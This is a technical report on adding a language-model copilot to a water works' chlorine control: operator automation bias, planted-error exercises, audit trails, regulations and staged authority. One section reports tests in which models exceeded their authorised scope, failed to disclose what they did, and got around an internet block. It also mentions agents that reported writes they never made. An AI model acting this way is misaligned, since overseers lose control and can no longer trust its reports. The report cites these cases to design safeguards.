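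The group with the aid responded faster and performed better in two of the three scenarios. In the third and most complex, the groups didn't differ significantly. The aid appears to have reduced participants' understanding of the plant. When the researchers interrupted them to ask about its state and what would happen next, the group with the aid scored significantly lower. But in a questionnaire after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. An owner therefore can't rely on operators' own ratings to find out whether they still follow the process.

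Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, appear to analyse the same experiment but rate overall performance higher in the group without the aid. They describe this rating as a measure of how correctly participants stabilised the plant, while Mietkiewicz and colleagues based theirs on the time to clear an alarm. The aid seems to have made people faster, but whether it improved their overall performance depends on which measure is used.

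Neither analysis shows whether the participants would have caught bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the aid's suggestions as ideal and counted any departure as an error, so an operator who blindly followed every suggestion would have scored perfectly.

*Shadow operator* (2023) comes closer to testing this. Software ran a simulated air separation plant and made wrong decisions at set moments in three tasks, and two operators had to notice and take over. Even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the wrong decision, partly because the decision's effects took time to appear. The operator who had trained with the software took over sooner than the one who hadn't, but comparing two people is very weak evidence. At the water works the effects would take even longer to appear, so operators there would have to check advice before accepting it.

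None of these aids was a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A copilot may make the bias worse because, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible, and the fluency doesn't depend on the advice being right. The most direct evidence is still Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, which didn't involve operators or a plant.

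### Measuring judgement at the water works

The works can measure its own operators' judgement by planting known errors in simulator exercises. Engineers connect the copilot's screens to a simulated chlorine process and mix wrong recommendations with good ones. The errors should resemble those a copilot might really make:

- It recommends 0.95 mg/L when the samples call for 1.05.
- It attributes a drop in chlorine feed to a cleaner river, although a hand-tested sample shows that the analyser reads too high.
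- It proposes a sensible setpoint for yesterday's flow.
- It leaves out of the shift summary that the low-residual alarm sounded twice.

The last one tests for errors of omission. In every case, the operator must have access to the information that reveals the error, because otherwise they could catch it only by luck.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often operators catch bad advice. If operators catch 5 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent, so the works should combine results from several operators and exercises. The errors should also be rare, because operators who see one every few minutes start looking for them. Operators also know they are in an exercise and will probably check more carefully than on an ordinary night, so the works should treat the measured rate as an upper limit.

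The works should keep planted errors in the simulator, even though testing on the live plant would be more realistic. On the live plant, the approval software could show a false recommendation and discard it if the operator accepted it. But an operator who believed the recommendation might instead act on it at the control screen, where nothing would block the change.

Three other measurements can show whether operators' judgement is weakening between exercises. One is how long they take to accept a recommendation after it appears. If they typically accept in three seconds, they can't have compared the residual, the flow and the last hand-tested sample. A long time is harder to interpret, because the operator may have been on the phone.

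The software can also log whether the operator opened the source data, such as the residual trend or the laboratory record. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who considered it important to validate the aid's advice opened more plant screens. Their eye-tracking showed that some participants looked only at the aid's advice, while others compared it with the procedures. An acceptance rate would not distinguish these habits. But opening a chart doesn't prove that someone understood it, and operators who know that the manager counts clicks will open charts just to be counted. The log is more useful for comparing shifts or months than for judging one person.

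The last measurement compares how each operator handles similar faults with the copilot on and off, in varying order. If operators miss more unannounced problems with the copilot on, as Skitka's students did, it is weakening their attention. If their scores without it fall from one year to the next, they are losing skill.

The exercises need experienced staff to be informative. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a study of this kind for electricity grids, which sought participants with substantial control-room expertise and placed them in a replica of a utility's control room. A small water works can't afford a replica, but a spare PLC, a simple model of the chlorine process and a copy of the operator's screen would be enough.

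### Remedies and the evidence for them

In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, errors didn't fall when participants worked in pairs, when each instruction included the word "Verify", or when training told them they must verify. Students whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The works should therefore show operators real examples of bad advice, but it can't expect training alone to solve the problem.

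The works can ask operators to enter their own setpoint or diagnosis before the copilot's advice appears. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. It also produces better data for detecting over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes measuring automation bias by counting the correct first judgements that people abandoned for wrong advice. If an operator enters 1.05, sees the copilot recommend 0.95 and changes to 0.95, the works can review that change.

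The method takes time, and an operator in a hurry can defeat it by entering the current setpoint every time. It also makes little sense when the operator asked for the change. The works could require a first view for every proposed decrease in chlorine and for a random one in ten of the other recommendations, except during an emergency.

**Showing uncertainty** has less support. Skitka's students knew the aid was fallible and followed it anyway, so a permanent notice saying "AI can make mistakes" will probably achieve little. A warning about the particular recommendation is more promising, if fixed software calculates it. The aid in the formaldehyde experiment had a version of this. A separate model of the process calculated an acceptable range, and the aid showed an exact value only if it fell inside that range. Otherwise the participant saw only the range. The researchers didn't test this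 feature by itself, so its effect on judgement is unknown.

At the water works, the screen could show "analyser 0.3 mg/L above the last hand-tested sample" beside a proposed decrease, which would give the operator a reason to doubt this recommendation and something to check. A longer explanation from the copilot may make the operator less likely to doubt it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

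Making advice easier to check may do more than urging operators to be careful. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people miss errors, and that training and new procedures don't address all the causes. An operator may accept advice without sampling the water because the nearest sampling point is ten minutes' walk away and nobody else is there to watch the alarms. A sampling tap beside the control room would remove that cause.

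**Practice without the tool.** An operator who rarely works out a chlorine dose may forget how, and then can't recognise a wrong one. The evidence is indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a subject when they had learned least. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the plant better, and recommend using the procedures whenever time permits. Neither finding shows how quickly experienced operators lose skill or how much practice prevents it.

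Practice is still worth the modest effort, because the copilot will sometimes be unavailable. One shift a month without it would be a reasonable start. The operators should also practise the calculation behind most dosing advice. If the dose is 1.4 mg/L and the residual is 0.8 mg/L, the water consumes 0.6 mg/L, so restoring a residual of 1.0 mg/L takes a dose of 1.6 mg/L. Anyone who can do this in their head can reject a recommendation of 2.6 mg/L without opening another screen. The works can use the exercises with the copilot switched off to judge whether one shift a month is enough.

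### Responsibility when acceptance is routine

How much responsibility an operator can fairly bear for accepting bad advice depends on whether they could have checked it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an example from a cheese plant. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the operator starts an automatic flush with cleaning fluid. If the sensor is faulty and the container is still full, detergent mixes with the milk, and green liquid reaches the production line about five minutes later. To check the sensor, the operator has to leave the control room for about 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look inside the container. The plant's owner can hardly expect that check at every alert, particularly when the operator is alone.

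The manager of the water works decides how many recommendations arrive, how many people are on shift and how far away the sampling tap is. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* likewise argues that designers' choice of how much to automate has social and ethical consequences as well as technical ones. The works should therefore specify which checks it expects for each type of recommendation and give operators the time and data to do them. An operator who skips a quick, required check bears some responsibility for the result. If exercises have shown that the whole team catches only a quarter of the errors and the manager has changed nothing, the manager bears most of the responsibility.

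The measured figure also belongs in the plant's hazard analysis. If engineers assume that operators catch nine in ten of the copilot's errors, they will expect 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations to reach the process. With team B, 15 do. Until results in the exercises improve, the plant should analyse the copilot's advice as if the copilot could write the setpoint itself, and apply the same limits to accepted recommendations as to its writes. A value that an operator retypes bypasses the write guard, so the PLC's program has to enforce those limits.

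## Recording who and what made each change

When an operator retypes a value that the copilot proposed, it reaches the PLC under the operator's name. After an upset, an investigator has to find out whether the operator, the copilot, a script or the PLC's own program changed a value, and what information the change was based on.

Suppose the low-chlorine alarm sounds at 02:20, and the historian shows that the base dose fell from 1.4 to 0.8 mg/L ten minutes earlier. An operator may have mistyped the dose or followed the copilot's advice. The copilot may have written the new value through someone's open session, a scheduled script may have loaded an old recipe, or a download may have reset the dose. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the historian's trend looks the same in every case.

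### How the trail breaks

If a copilot works in an engineer's session, the log records its changes under the engineer's name. The engineer may truthfully deny making a change but can't prove it. Generic accounts are worse because several people and programs could share them. A sample log entry published for WinCC OA, a supervisory system, shows that an alarm was suppressed and gives the computer's name, the reason and the user "root", which is usually an administrator account.

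The trail breaks in another place when an operator pastes or retypes the copilot's draft. The log correctly shows that the operator entered 0.8 but contains nothing about the copilot. The works can number each proposal and ask operators to enter that number with the change. If the operator forgets, the investigator can search the copilot's log for a proposal of 0.8 shortly before 02:10, though a match wouldn't prove that the operator had read it.

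Some controllers don't record names. Siemens' *Recording user activity on a SIMATIC Controller using a SIEM System* (2017) describes a workaround for process controllers that have no user accounts and accept anyone with the correct password. A central log system takes the network address from the controller's log entry, finds the workstation with that address and looks up who had logged in there. This works only if addresses stay the same and one person at a time uses each workstation. If the change came from a computer that isn't listed in the log system, the method produces neither a name nor an alarm. If a copilot made the change from an engineer's workstation, the method would attribute it to the engineer.

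CISA advises owners to configure logging so that the AI's identity is distinct from the usual user and machine identities. At the water works, the operator, the copilot and the server it runs on would each have their own identity. Scripts need their own accounts too, or a script's write could look like the copilot's. CISA also recommends logging the AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps.

### The minimum record

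A separate account identifies the copilot but doesn't explain the change. A complete record needs eleven items, shown here for a 0.05 mg/L increase in the residual setpoint.

| Item | Record 2214 |
|---|---|
| Person | Operator 07, badge login |
| Copilot identity and version | Account "copilot-chlorine"; model 7.2, instructions 12, tool list 5 |
| Request | 14:01:10, "Chlorine is low at the far end of town, so raise it slightly" |
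| Data consulted | Residual 1.0 mg/L and flow 500 m³/h at 14:00:30; farthest street 0.30 mg/L at 11:00 |
| Proposal | Residual setpoint from 1.00 to 1.05 mg/L |
| Human edits | None |
| Approval | Operator 07 at 14:03:05, valid for 10 minutes |
| Guard decision | Permitted under limits version 3 |
| Command sent | 14:03:06, write 1.05 to the residual setpoint |
| Value read back | 1.05 at 14:03:07 |
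| Program version | PLC program 41, with its fingerprint |

The record should contain the readings the copilot received as well as the query that fetched them. The one-way gateway resends the past day's readings to fill gaps, so the same query run a week later may return values the copilot never had. The record also has to include the copilot's proposal word for word, because the model may answer differently if an investigator repeats the question.

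The copilot's version includes its instructions and tool list, since a change to either can affect its behaviour as much as a new model. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the plant should ask the vendor to return an exact version identifier with every answer.

### OPC UA audit events

The write guard can create most of record 2214, but an investigator also needs evidence from the system that received the write. OPC UA provides this through audit events, which are messages a server issues to record certain client actions. OPC Foundation's *6.5 Auditing*, part of the standard, requires servers that support auditing to issue an event for any write that changes the state of the system, whether it succeeds or fails. The standard gives the example of an operator changing a setpoint.

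OPC Foundation's *4.14 Auditing* explains how the client's and server's logs are linked. The client creates a log entry, then sends that entry's identifier with the request, and the server copies the identifier into its own entry. At the water works, the guard is the client and sends "2214" with its write. Someone who starts from the PLC's event can therefore find the guard's record, which leads to the operator who approved the change.

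The table shows the main fields, which come from OPC Foundation's *6.4.3 AuditEventType* and OPC Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType*.

| Field | Value for record 2214 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ClientUserId | copilot-chlorine | Empty if the client connected anonymously |
| ClientApplicationUri | The write guard's identifier | Optional |
| ClientAuditEntryId | 2214 | May hold only a network address if a certificate check fails |
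| ActionTimeStamp | 14:03:06 | Depends on accurate clocks |
| OldValue | 1.00 | The server may leave it empty |
| NewValue | 1.05 | – |
| Status | True, meaning the write succeeded | – |

Engineers can prevent the first weakness by turning off guest access. EPICS's *Configuring the OPC UA Server on a Siemens S7-1500 Series PLC* describes this setting. The guard can supply a missing old value by reading the setpoint before it writes.

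Failed writes are worth a separate alarm. If the PLC rejects a write to the base dose from the copilot's account, that write has already got past the guard.

The standard doesn't require audit events for successful reads, so only the copilot's application can record which data the copilot read. A method call produces an event for the call itself, so if "PrepareForStorm" writes six values, the method's code should log each one. Events also don't have to be saved to disk, so the works needs a program that subscribes to them and saves them.

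Intermediate servers can hide the original user. According to CommSvr's *Standard Event Types*, a server passing on a request may substitute one of its own accounts but must preserve the audit entry's identifier, which an investigator then needs to find the person. Some products support only part of this, according to OPC Foundation's *4.4.1.3 Auditing*, so an engineer should change a setpoint on a spare PLC and check which audit fields arrive.

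### The controller's own log

Controllers also keep security logs, which mainly cover changes to the program and configuration. Siemens' *Product Information about Syslog Messages* (2023) lists the messages that S7-1500 controllers can send to a central log server. The list includes logins, program and configuration changes, operating modes and clock changes, but has no message for an ordinary value write. The log could therefore record a program download at 02:10, but not a write of 0.8 to the base dose. Sending these messages requires TIA Portal V19 and controller firmware 3.1, according to a post on Siemens' support forum (Pegaia, 2023), so older controllers may not be able to do it.

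The controller has limited space for log entries. When an S7-1500's log is full, it overwrites the oldest entries, and it reports this only if engineers have set up a log server. PLCnext's *Security logging* (2024) describes a controller that deletes messages once its log reaches a limit, which is 10 megabytes by default. The works should send entries to another computer as the controller records them.

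With these logs and the supervisory system's own, the investigator can narrow down what happened to the base dose:

| Evidence from 02:10 | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| Successful write from the copilot's account | The copilot, with wrong permissions on the PLC |
| Entry under an operator's name in the supervisory system's log | The operator, possibly on the copilot's advice |
| Successful write from a script's account | The script |
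| Program-change message from the PLC | A download that reset the value |
| None of these | The PLC's program, or software on a connection that nobody logs |

### Comparing the running program with the approved one

A program-change message shows that the program changed, but not which lines. For that the works needs version control, which is software that keeps every saved version of a file with its time and author. The copilot should save its drafts under its own account and the engineer should save edits separately, so that comparing the two versions shows what each contributed. This is the record for the storm rule:

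| Item | Record 2260 |
|---|---|
| Person | Control engineer 02 |
| Copilot identity and version | Account "copilot-engineering"; model 7.2, instructions 4, tool list 9 |
| Request | "Draft a rule that raises the base dose when the trim stays at its ceiling" |
| Data consulted | PLC program 41; residual and trim during the last three storms |
| Proposal | Draft 42a: raise the base dose from 1.4 to 1.8 mg/L after 10 minutes |
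| Human edits | Draft 42b: the engineer changed 10 minutes to 15 |
| Approval | Engineer and manager signed for 42b; the operator agreed to stop the flow |
| Guard decision | None, because the write guard doesn't handle downloads; the engineer's comparison found only the storm rule |
| Command sent | Download by control engineer 02 at 10:18; keyswitch out of RUN from 10:14 to 10:34 |
| Value read back | Program read from the PLC at 10:26, fingerprint identical to 42b; base dose 1.4, setpoint 1.00 |
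| Program version | 41 before, 42 after |

Version control contains only what people and programs save in it. If someone edits the PLC directly, the running program no longer matches the approved file. The works should therefore read the program from the PLC every night and compare it with the approved version. The comparison should list setpoints and other live values separately, because operators change these legitimately.

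A nightly comparison would miss a change that someone made at 09:00 and reversed at noon. The PLC's program-change messages would reveal it, so each method covers a weakness in the other.

### Clocks and storage

If the PLC's clock is three minutes slow, its event for record 2214 is stamped 14:00:06, about a minute before the operator asked for the change. An investigator could conclude that the copilot acted first. All the computers should take their time from one source, and the log server should add the time it received each entry. The shared identifier links the entries even when their times disagree.

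The OPC Foundation warns that someone who can alter or delete log entries can hide a security breach, but its standard leaves the protection of logs to owners and suppliers. IEC 62443, in the wording that Siemens reproduces, requires a system to protect its records from unauthorised changes. At the highest security level, the system must also be able to write records to hardware-enforced write-once media. The requirement to be able to attribute actions to software and devices, as well as people, applies only at that level, so a plant that meets a lower level may be unable to identify which actions its copilot took.

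The water works can use a log server that lets the guard and the PLC add entries but not edit old ones. The copilot should have no account on that server. If the guard can't save an entry, it should refuse the copilot's write and alert the operator, while the PLC and the control screens keep working.

### Why the copilot's explanation isn't evidence

If an investigator asks the copilot why it lowered the dose, the model will produce a plausible answer the same way it produces any other text, without consulting a stored record of its earlier computation. It may not have the original conversation, and the maker may have replaced the model since. In the trial on the dry-air plant, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made.

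Evidence of a write has to come from software that handled it. The prototype servers that Xavier and colleagues built return a structured result for each tool call, with a success flag, any data or error, and details such as the device address and the number of attempts. The model doesn't produce this result, and an owner could save each one before the model receives it.

The works should still keep the copilot's explanations, because they show what the operator read before approving a change. That matters when the manager has to decide whether the operator had a fair chance to notice a mistake.

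### What three sets of rules require

The **EU Machinery Regulation** applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. It covers machines rather than whole plants and puts most duties on manufacturers. Annex III requires machinery to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in software that matters for compliance with the health and safety requirements. It also requires a log of interventions and of new safety software versions, available for five years after each upload. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives wanted both requirements postponed to 11 December 2027, so manufacturers may need to check the current date.

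A bottling line that goes on sale after the start date would be covered, while one already in use generally would not, though a later change can alter this. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a software change can be a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates a hazard that requires, for example, a new guard and changes to the safety controls. A copilot-drafted edit that doubled a conveyor's speed might qualify, but one that raised the chlorine setpoint by 0.05 mg/L would not.

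**21 CFR Part 11** is a US rule covering electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires companies to keep, such as a medicine maker's batch records. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of each entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and companies must keep the trail as long as the record. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, so a copilot can't sign for an operator. The rule doesn't require a company to record which model proposed a change.

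The **NERC CIP-010** standard covers control systems with a high or medium impact on the reliability of the North American power grid. Owners must keep a baseline of items such as firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and must authorise and document any departure from it. They must also check high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. The baseline doesn't include setpoints. It might include a controller's program as custom software, but an owner should confirm this with the regional body that audits compliance.

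The two North American rules don't apply to the example water works, and the Machinery Regulation would apply to only some of its equipment. None of the three requires all eleven items, so a plant that does only what the law requires may still be unable to tell whether its copilot caused an upset.

### Volume, retention and privacy

If the copilot checks the chlorine data 288 times a day and each check produces 50 kilobytes of records, it will generate about 14 megabytes a day, or 5 gigabytes a year. These records would cost little to store but would be tedious to search. The works could delete records of routine reads after 90 days and keep all records connected with a proposal, including the readings it was based on.

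Records of changes need to last for years because some mistakes surface late. If an alarm fails to sound two years after someone lowered its limit, the investigator will need the record of that change. A simple rule is to keep each record for as long as the change is in effect and for a few years afterwards, or longer where the law requires it.

The same records show when each operator worked, what they asked and how quickly they approved changes. Operators who expect the manager to use this against them may avoid the copilot's screen and retype its advice elsewhere, so the records again fail to link the change to the copilot. In the EU, these records are also personal data. Replacing names with codes such as "Operator 07" helps a little, but if only one operator works the night shift, anyone with the rota can identify that person. An agreement with staff on who may open the records, and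 for what purposes, is more useful. OPC UA can support such an agreement by withholding private fields from users without the right to see them.

The log also needs protection from outsiders. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted attacks, and this log would show them every limit the guard enforces.

### Edits that nobody can divide

An engineer and a copilot may rewrite the same twenty lines thirty times in an afternoon. Saving each version shows who typed what, but the engineer may have typed the copilot's idea, or the copilot may have tidied up the engineer's mistake. Assigning each line to one of them would seem more precise than it is.

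The plant can instead mark the whole change as "copilot-assisted", with the model's version, and hold the approver responsible for checking all of it. If the copilot's maker later announces that model 7.2 sometimes drops minus signs, engineers can find and recheck every change marked with that version. Code that an engineer wrote alone after reading the copilot's advice won't carry the mark, so the recheck should also cover unmarked changes to the same parts of the program made while model 7.2 was in use.

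## Deciding when to give a copilot more authority

Once a manager has a year of good records, someone will eventually argue that they justify giving the copilot more authority. Suppose the copilot at the water works can raise the residual setpoint only after an operator approves each change. The next step would be to let it do so without approval.

### Who wants copilots to do more

Some of the pressure to give copilots more authority comes from plants that are losing experienced staff. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has let AI control part of a chemical plant since 2022. When the automation company Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS would officially adopt Yokogawa's AI, an ENEOS director named the retirement of experienced personnel among the industry's severe challenges. But a shortage of engineers leaves fewer people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

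Operators may also tire of carrying out advice by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's data-centre operators first received cooling recommendations from an AI. They said that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual step.

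Companies that sell copilots have their own reasons to give them more authority. Automation World reports that Siemens promotes "goal-based automation", in which a manufacturer sets a goal and the AI works out how to achieve it. According to Chemical Processing, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE say their agents will leave plant staff in control of critical decisions, though the agents may initiate corrective actions. Once one company advertises agents that act, its competitors have a commercial reason to do the same, whether or not a particular plant would benefit.

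Savings are the easiest argument to put in a budget. Lowering the residual setpoint at the water works from 1.0 to 0.9 mg/L would cut the chlorine feed from 700 to 650 grams an hour, or about 7 per cent, but it would also cut the chlorine reaching the farthest streets from 0.3 to 0.2 mg/L. Savings often come from running closer to a limit, so an owner should ask which safety margin the change would reduce.

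### Measured savings and makers' claims

The best-known figure comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which reported in 2016 that its recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent in tests at one live data centre. In 2018 Gasparik and colleagues reported that direct control had brought an improvement of 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent nine months later. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that figures like these aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can save.

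A later test, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), was much more careful. The researchers put an AI controller in charge of the cooling plants at a university and a mixed-use building, alternating daily with the existing rule-based controller for three months. They discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the AI, the plants used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The researchers' employers, DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, had an interest in the result, but the method deals with the most obvious sources of error.

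| System | Reported saving | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recommendations | Up to 40% of cooling energy | Apparently the same site with the recommendations off | Test at one data centre |
| Google, direct control | 12%, later about 30% | Performance before AI control | Company's own figures |
| Two commercial buildings | 9% and 13% of cooling-plant energy | A rule-based controller, tuned before the test | Alternating days for three months |
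| ENEOS chemical plant | About 40% of steam | Operators moving valves by hand | Company's own figures from a year-long trial |
| Aramco's Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% of steam and amine, about 5% of power | Not stated | Initial results |

A plant whose automatic controls already work well can't expect the 40 per cent saving that ENEOS reports, because ENEOS was replacing manual control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that evidence from real deployments has lagged behind the algorithms, and that some controllers performed worse in the field when conditions changed. These savings figures also don't show how often a controller made a harmful move.

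### Controllers that moved from advice to direct control

Every five minutes, Google's system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how possible changes would affect energy use. It discards changes whose predictions are too uncertain or that would break the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen changes against a second set of limits. Google gave up some energy savings by keeping the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time.

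The effect of Google's approach on its own data centres is hard to isolate. Google reports that they used 1.09 times as much energy in 2025 as the computers inside them, which is a low ratio, but building design and equipment also affect it. The approach has also spread beyond Google. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account, now runs Phaidra. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* describes a 2026 deployment of a product that gives operators insights, so direct control hasn't replaced advice everywhere.

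Experts disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as reinforcement learning without a primary source that rules out predictive control, while Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to it. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) describe another Google controller as a reinforcement-learning agent, although their paper is titled *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*. The label matters little here because either kind of controller can change only the outputs that engineers have connected to it.

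Luo and colleagues tested an AI controller that received 50 measurements and set 12 outputs, each within a fixed range. It also had to obey 59 limits on its actions. A rule-based controller ran the plant until the building's operator flipped a switch to let the AI take over. The rule-based controller resumed automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action, and a person then had to flip the switch again to restore the AI's control. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, because the building managers had never had to write their constraints down so precisely. Owners who write limits for a copilot should expect to revise them.

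ENEOS used AI on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control had failed to keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global describes the handover in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage sponsored by Yokogawa. ENEOS and Yokogawa trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

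The AI controlled the valves directly only after that, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS says the AI has been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

During those 35 days, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The plant could return to normal control at any time, but some operators evidently felt they needed permission. The water works should tell its operators in writing that they may switch off the copilot's write access without asking anyone.

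At Fadhili, in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. They are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the existing control system's safety functions (Yokogawa, 2025). Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that engineers tested the agents' responses to a wide range of simulated disturbances. Yokogawa was still evaluating the installation when it announced the savings, so Fadhili is weaker evidence than the four years at ENEOS.

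### What carries over to a language model

The safeguards carry over well to copilots because a plant can give any kind of controller fixed limits, a trial under human approval and a way back to ordinary control. ENEOS also never relied on the AI as its only safety barrier, which is good practice with a copilot too.

The good safety records of systems like the cooling controller don't apply to a copilot, because a copilot's inputs are open-ended. A write guard can restrict the copilot to one output, whereas the cooling controller has 12. But the copilot at the water works is useful because it reads maintenance notes and customer complaints, and those inputs make it harder to test.

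Evidence about a copilot also builds up more slowly. The cooling controller made 288 decisions a day, one every five minutes, whereas a copilot that considers the residual setpoint might make 20.

ENEOS chose a task that conventional control had failed to do. At the water works, however, the PLC already keeps the chlorine residual steady, and a programmed rule handles storms. There would need to be evidence that the copilot adds something, for instance by linking complaints about the water to low chlorine in a particular street.

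### Whether models stay within their authorised scope

In 2026 some of the most capable language models went beyond their assignments in tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an attack on software outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. An Anthropic model took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI documented in cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

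OpenAI says its own evaluations show that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be right because they come from different tests. A plant owner therefore shouldn't treat a maker's general claim about scope as evidence of how a copilot will behave with the plant's tools.

In September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI has difficulty making a model persistent while keeping it in scope. In a plant, a more persistent copilot might respond to a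 refused write by trying every other tool it has.

A plant copilot needs far less freedom than these models had. In AISI's simulations, Astra could create fake identities, post comments and submit code. The water works copilot can only run some read queries and use one tool to change one number. If it exceeds its limits, the guard blocks the request, as happened repeatedly in Joo and Kim's trial.

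This is a good reason not to apply AISI's percentages to a guarded setpoint, but only while the interface stays narrow. An e-mail account or a command line would give the copilot other ways to act. The test results are much more relevant to a copilot on an engineering workstation, which already has something close to open computer access. Even a narrow interface can't prevent the copilot from giving operators a false account of what it did.

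### Five stages of promotion

The water works could give the copilot more authority in stages. The numbers are starting points for a slow process that has an independent shutdown, and each plant should set its own numbers.

| Stage | What happens | Needed to move on | What sends the copilot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline replay | Engineers give the copilot past data and review its proposals | 300 varied cases, including past storms, with no harmful proposal | Any harmful proposal: correct the cause and start again |
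| 2. Silent running | The copilot receives live data and logs proposals that operators don't see | Three months with no harmful proposal | A harmful proposal, or failure to notice missing data: back to replay |
| 3. Approved writes | An operator approves each change | Six months, plus exercises showing that operators catch planted errors | A harmful proposal or a false report of a write: back to silent running |
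| 4. Bounded writes for limited hours | The copilot raises the setpoint without approval on weekdays from 09:00 to 15:00 | Three months with no harmful write | A harmful write, an unexpected change in chlorine feed or a suspect analyser: back to approved writes |
| 5. Review | The manager, the control engineer and an operator decide whether to keep, extend or withdraw the permission | A signed decision, valid for a year | No new decision within the year: back to approved writes |

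Replay can make a copilot look better than it is. Luo and colleagues found that their early models often ignored the control actions but still predicted past data well, because the old controller had rarely varied those actions. They exposed this by changing one action at a time and comparing the prediction with cooling experts' expectations. The works can test its copilot in a similar way. If a case includes a sample of 0.30 mg/L from the farthest street and the copilot proposes an increase, engineers can change the sample to 0.60 mg/L and run the case again. The copilot should no longer propose the increase.

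Replay also can't show what the copilot's proposal would have done to the water, because the historian contains only the results of what the operators did. Silent running has the same weakness, but it tests the copilot on live data, including delays and gaps in that data. When the copilot and the operator disagree during silent running, an engineer should judge both choices without knowing which was the copilot's. The engineer should also review some cases where they agree, since both may be wrong.

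In the fourth stage, the control engineer is on site during the permitted hours. The copilot may raise the setpoint but not lower it, and the new value may be no more than 0.10 mg/L above the last one a person approved. Outside those hours, the copilot goes back to asking for approval.

Demotion should be automatic whenever software can detect the reason for it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a training run in which an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. In that time, 1,250 cubic metres of water would leave the works. The guard should therefore stop accepting unapproved writes at once, and only a person should be able to restore the permission. The setpoint should stay where it is until the operator decides what to do.

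### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the copilot makes 300 proposals and none is harmful. Its true rate of harmful proposals could still be well above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of a clean record over n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the record can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

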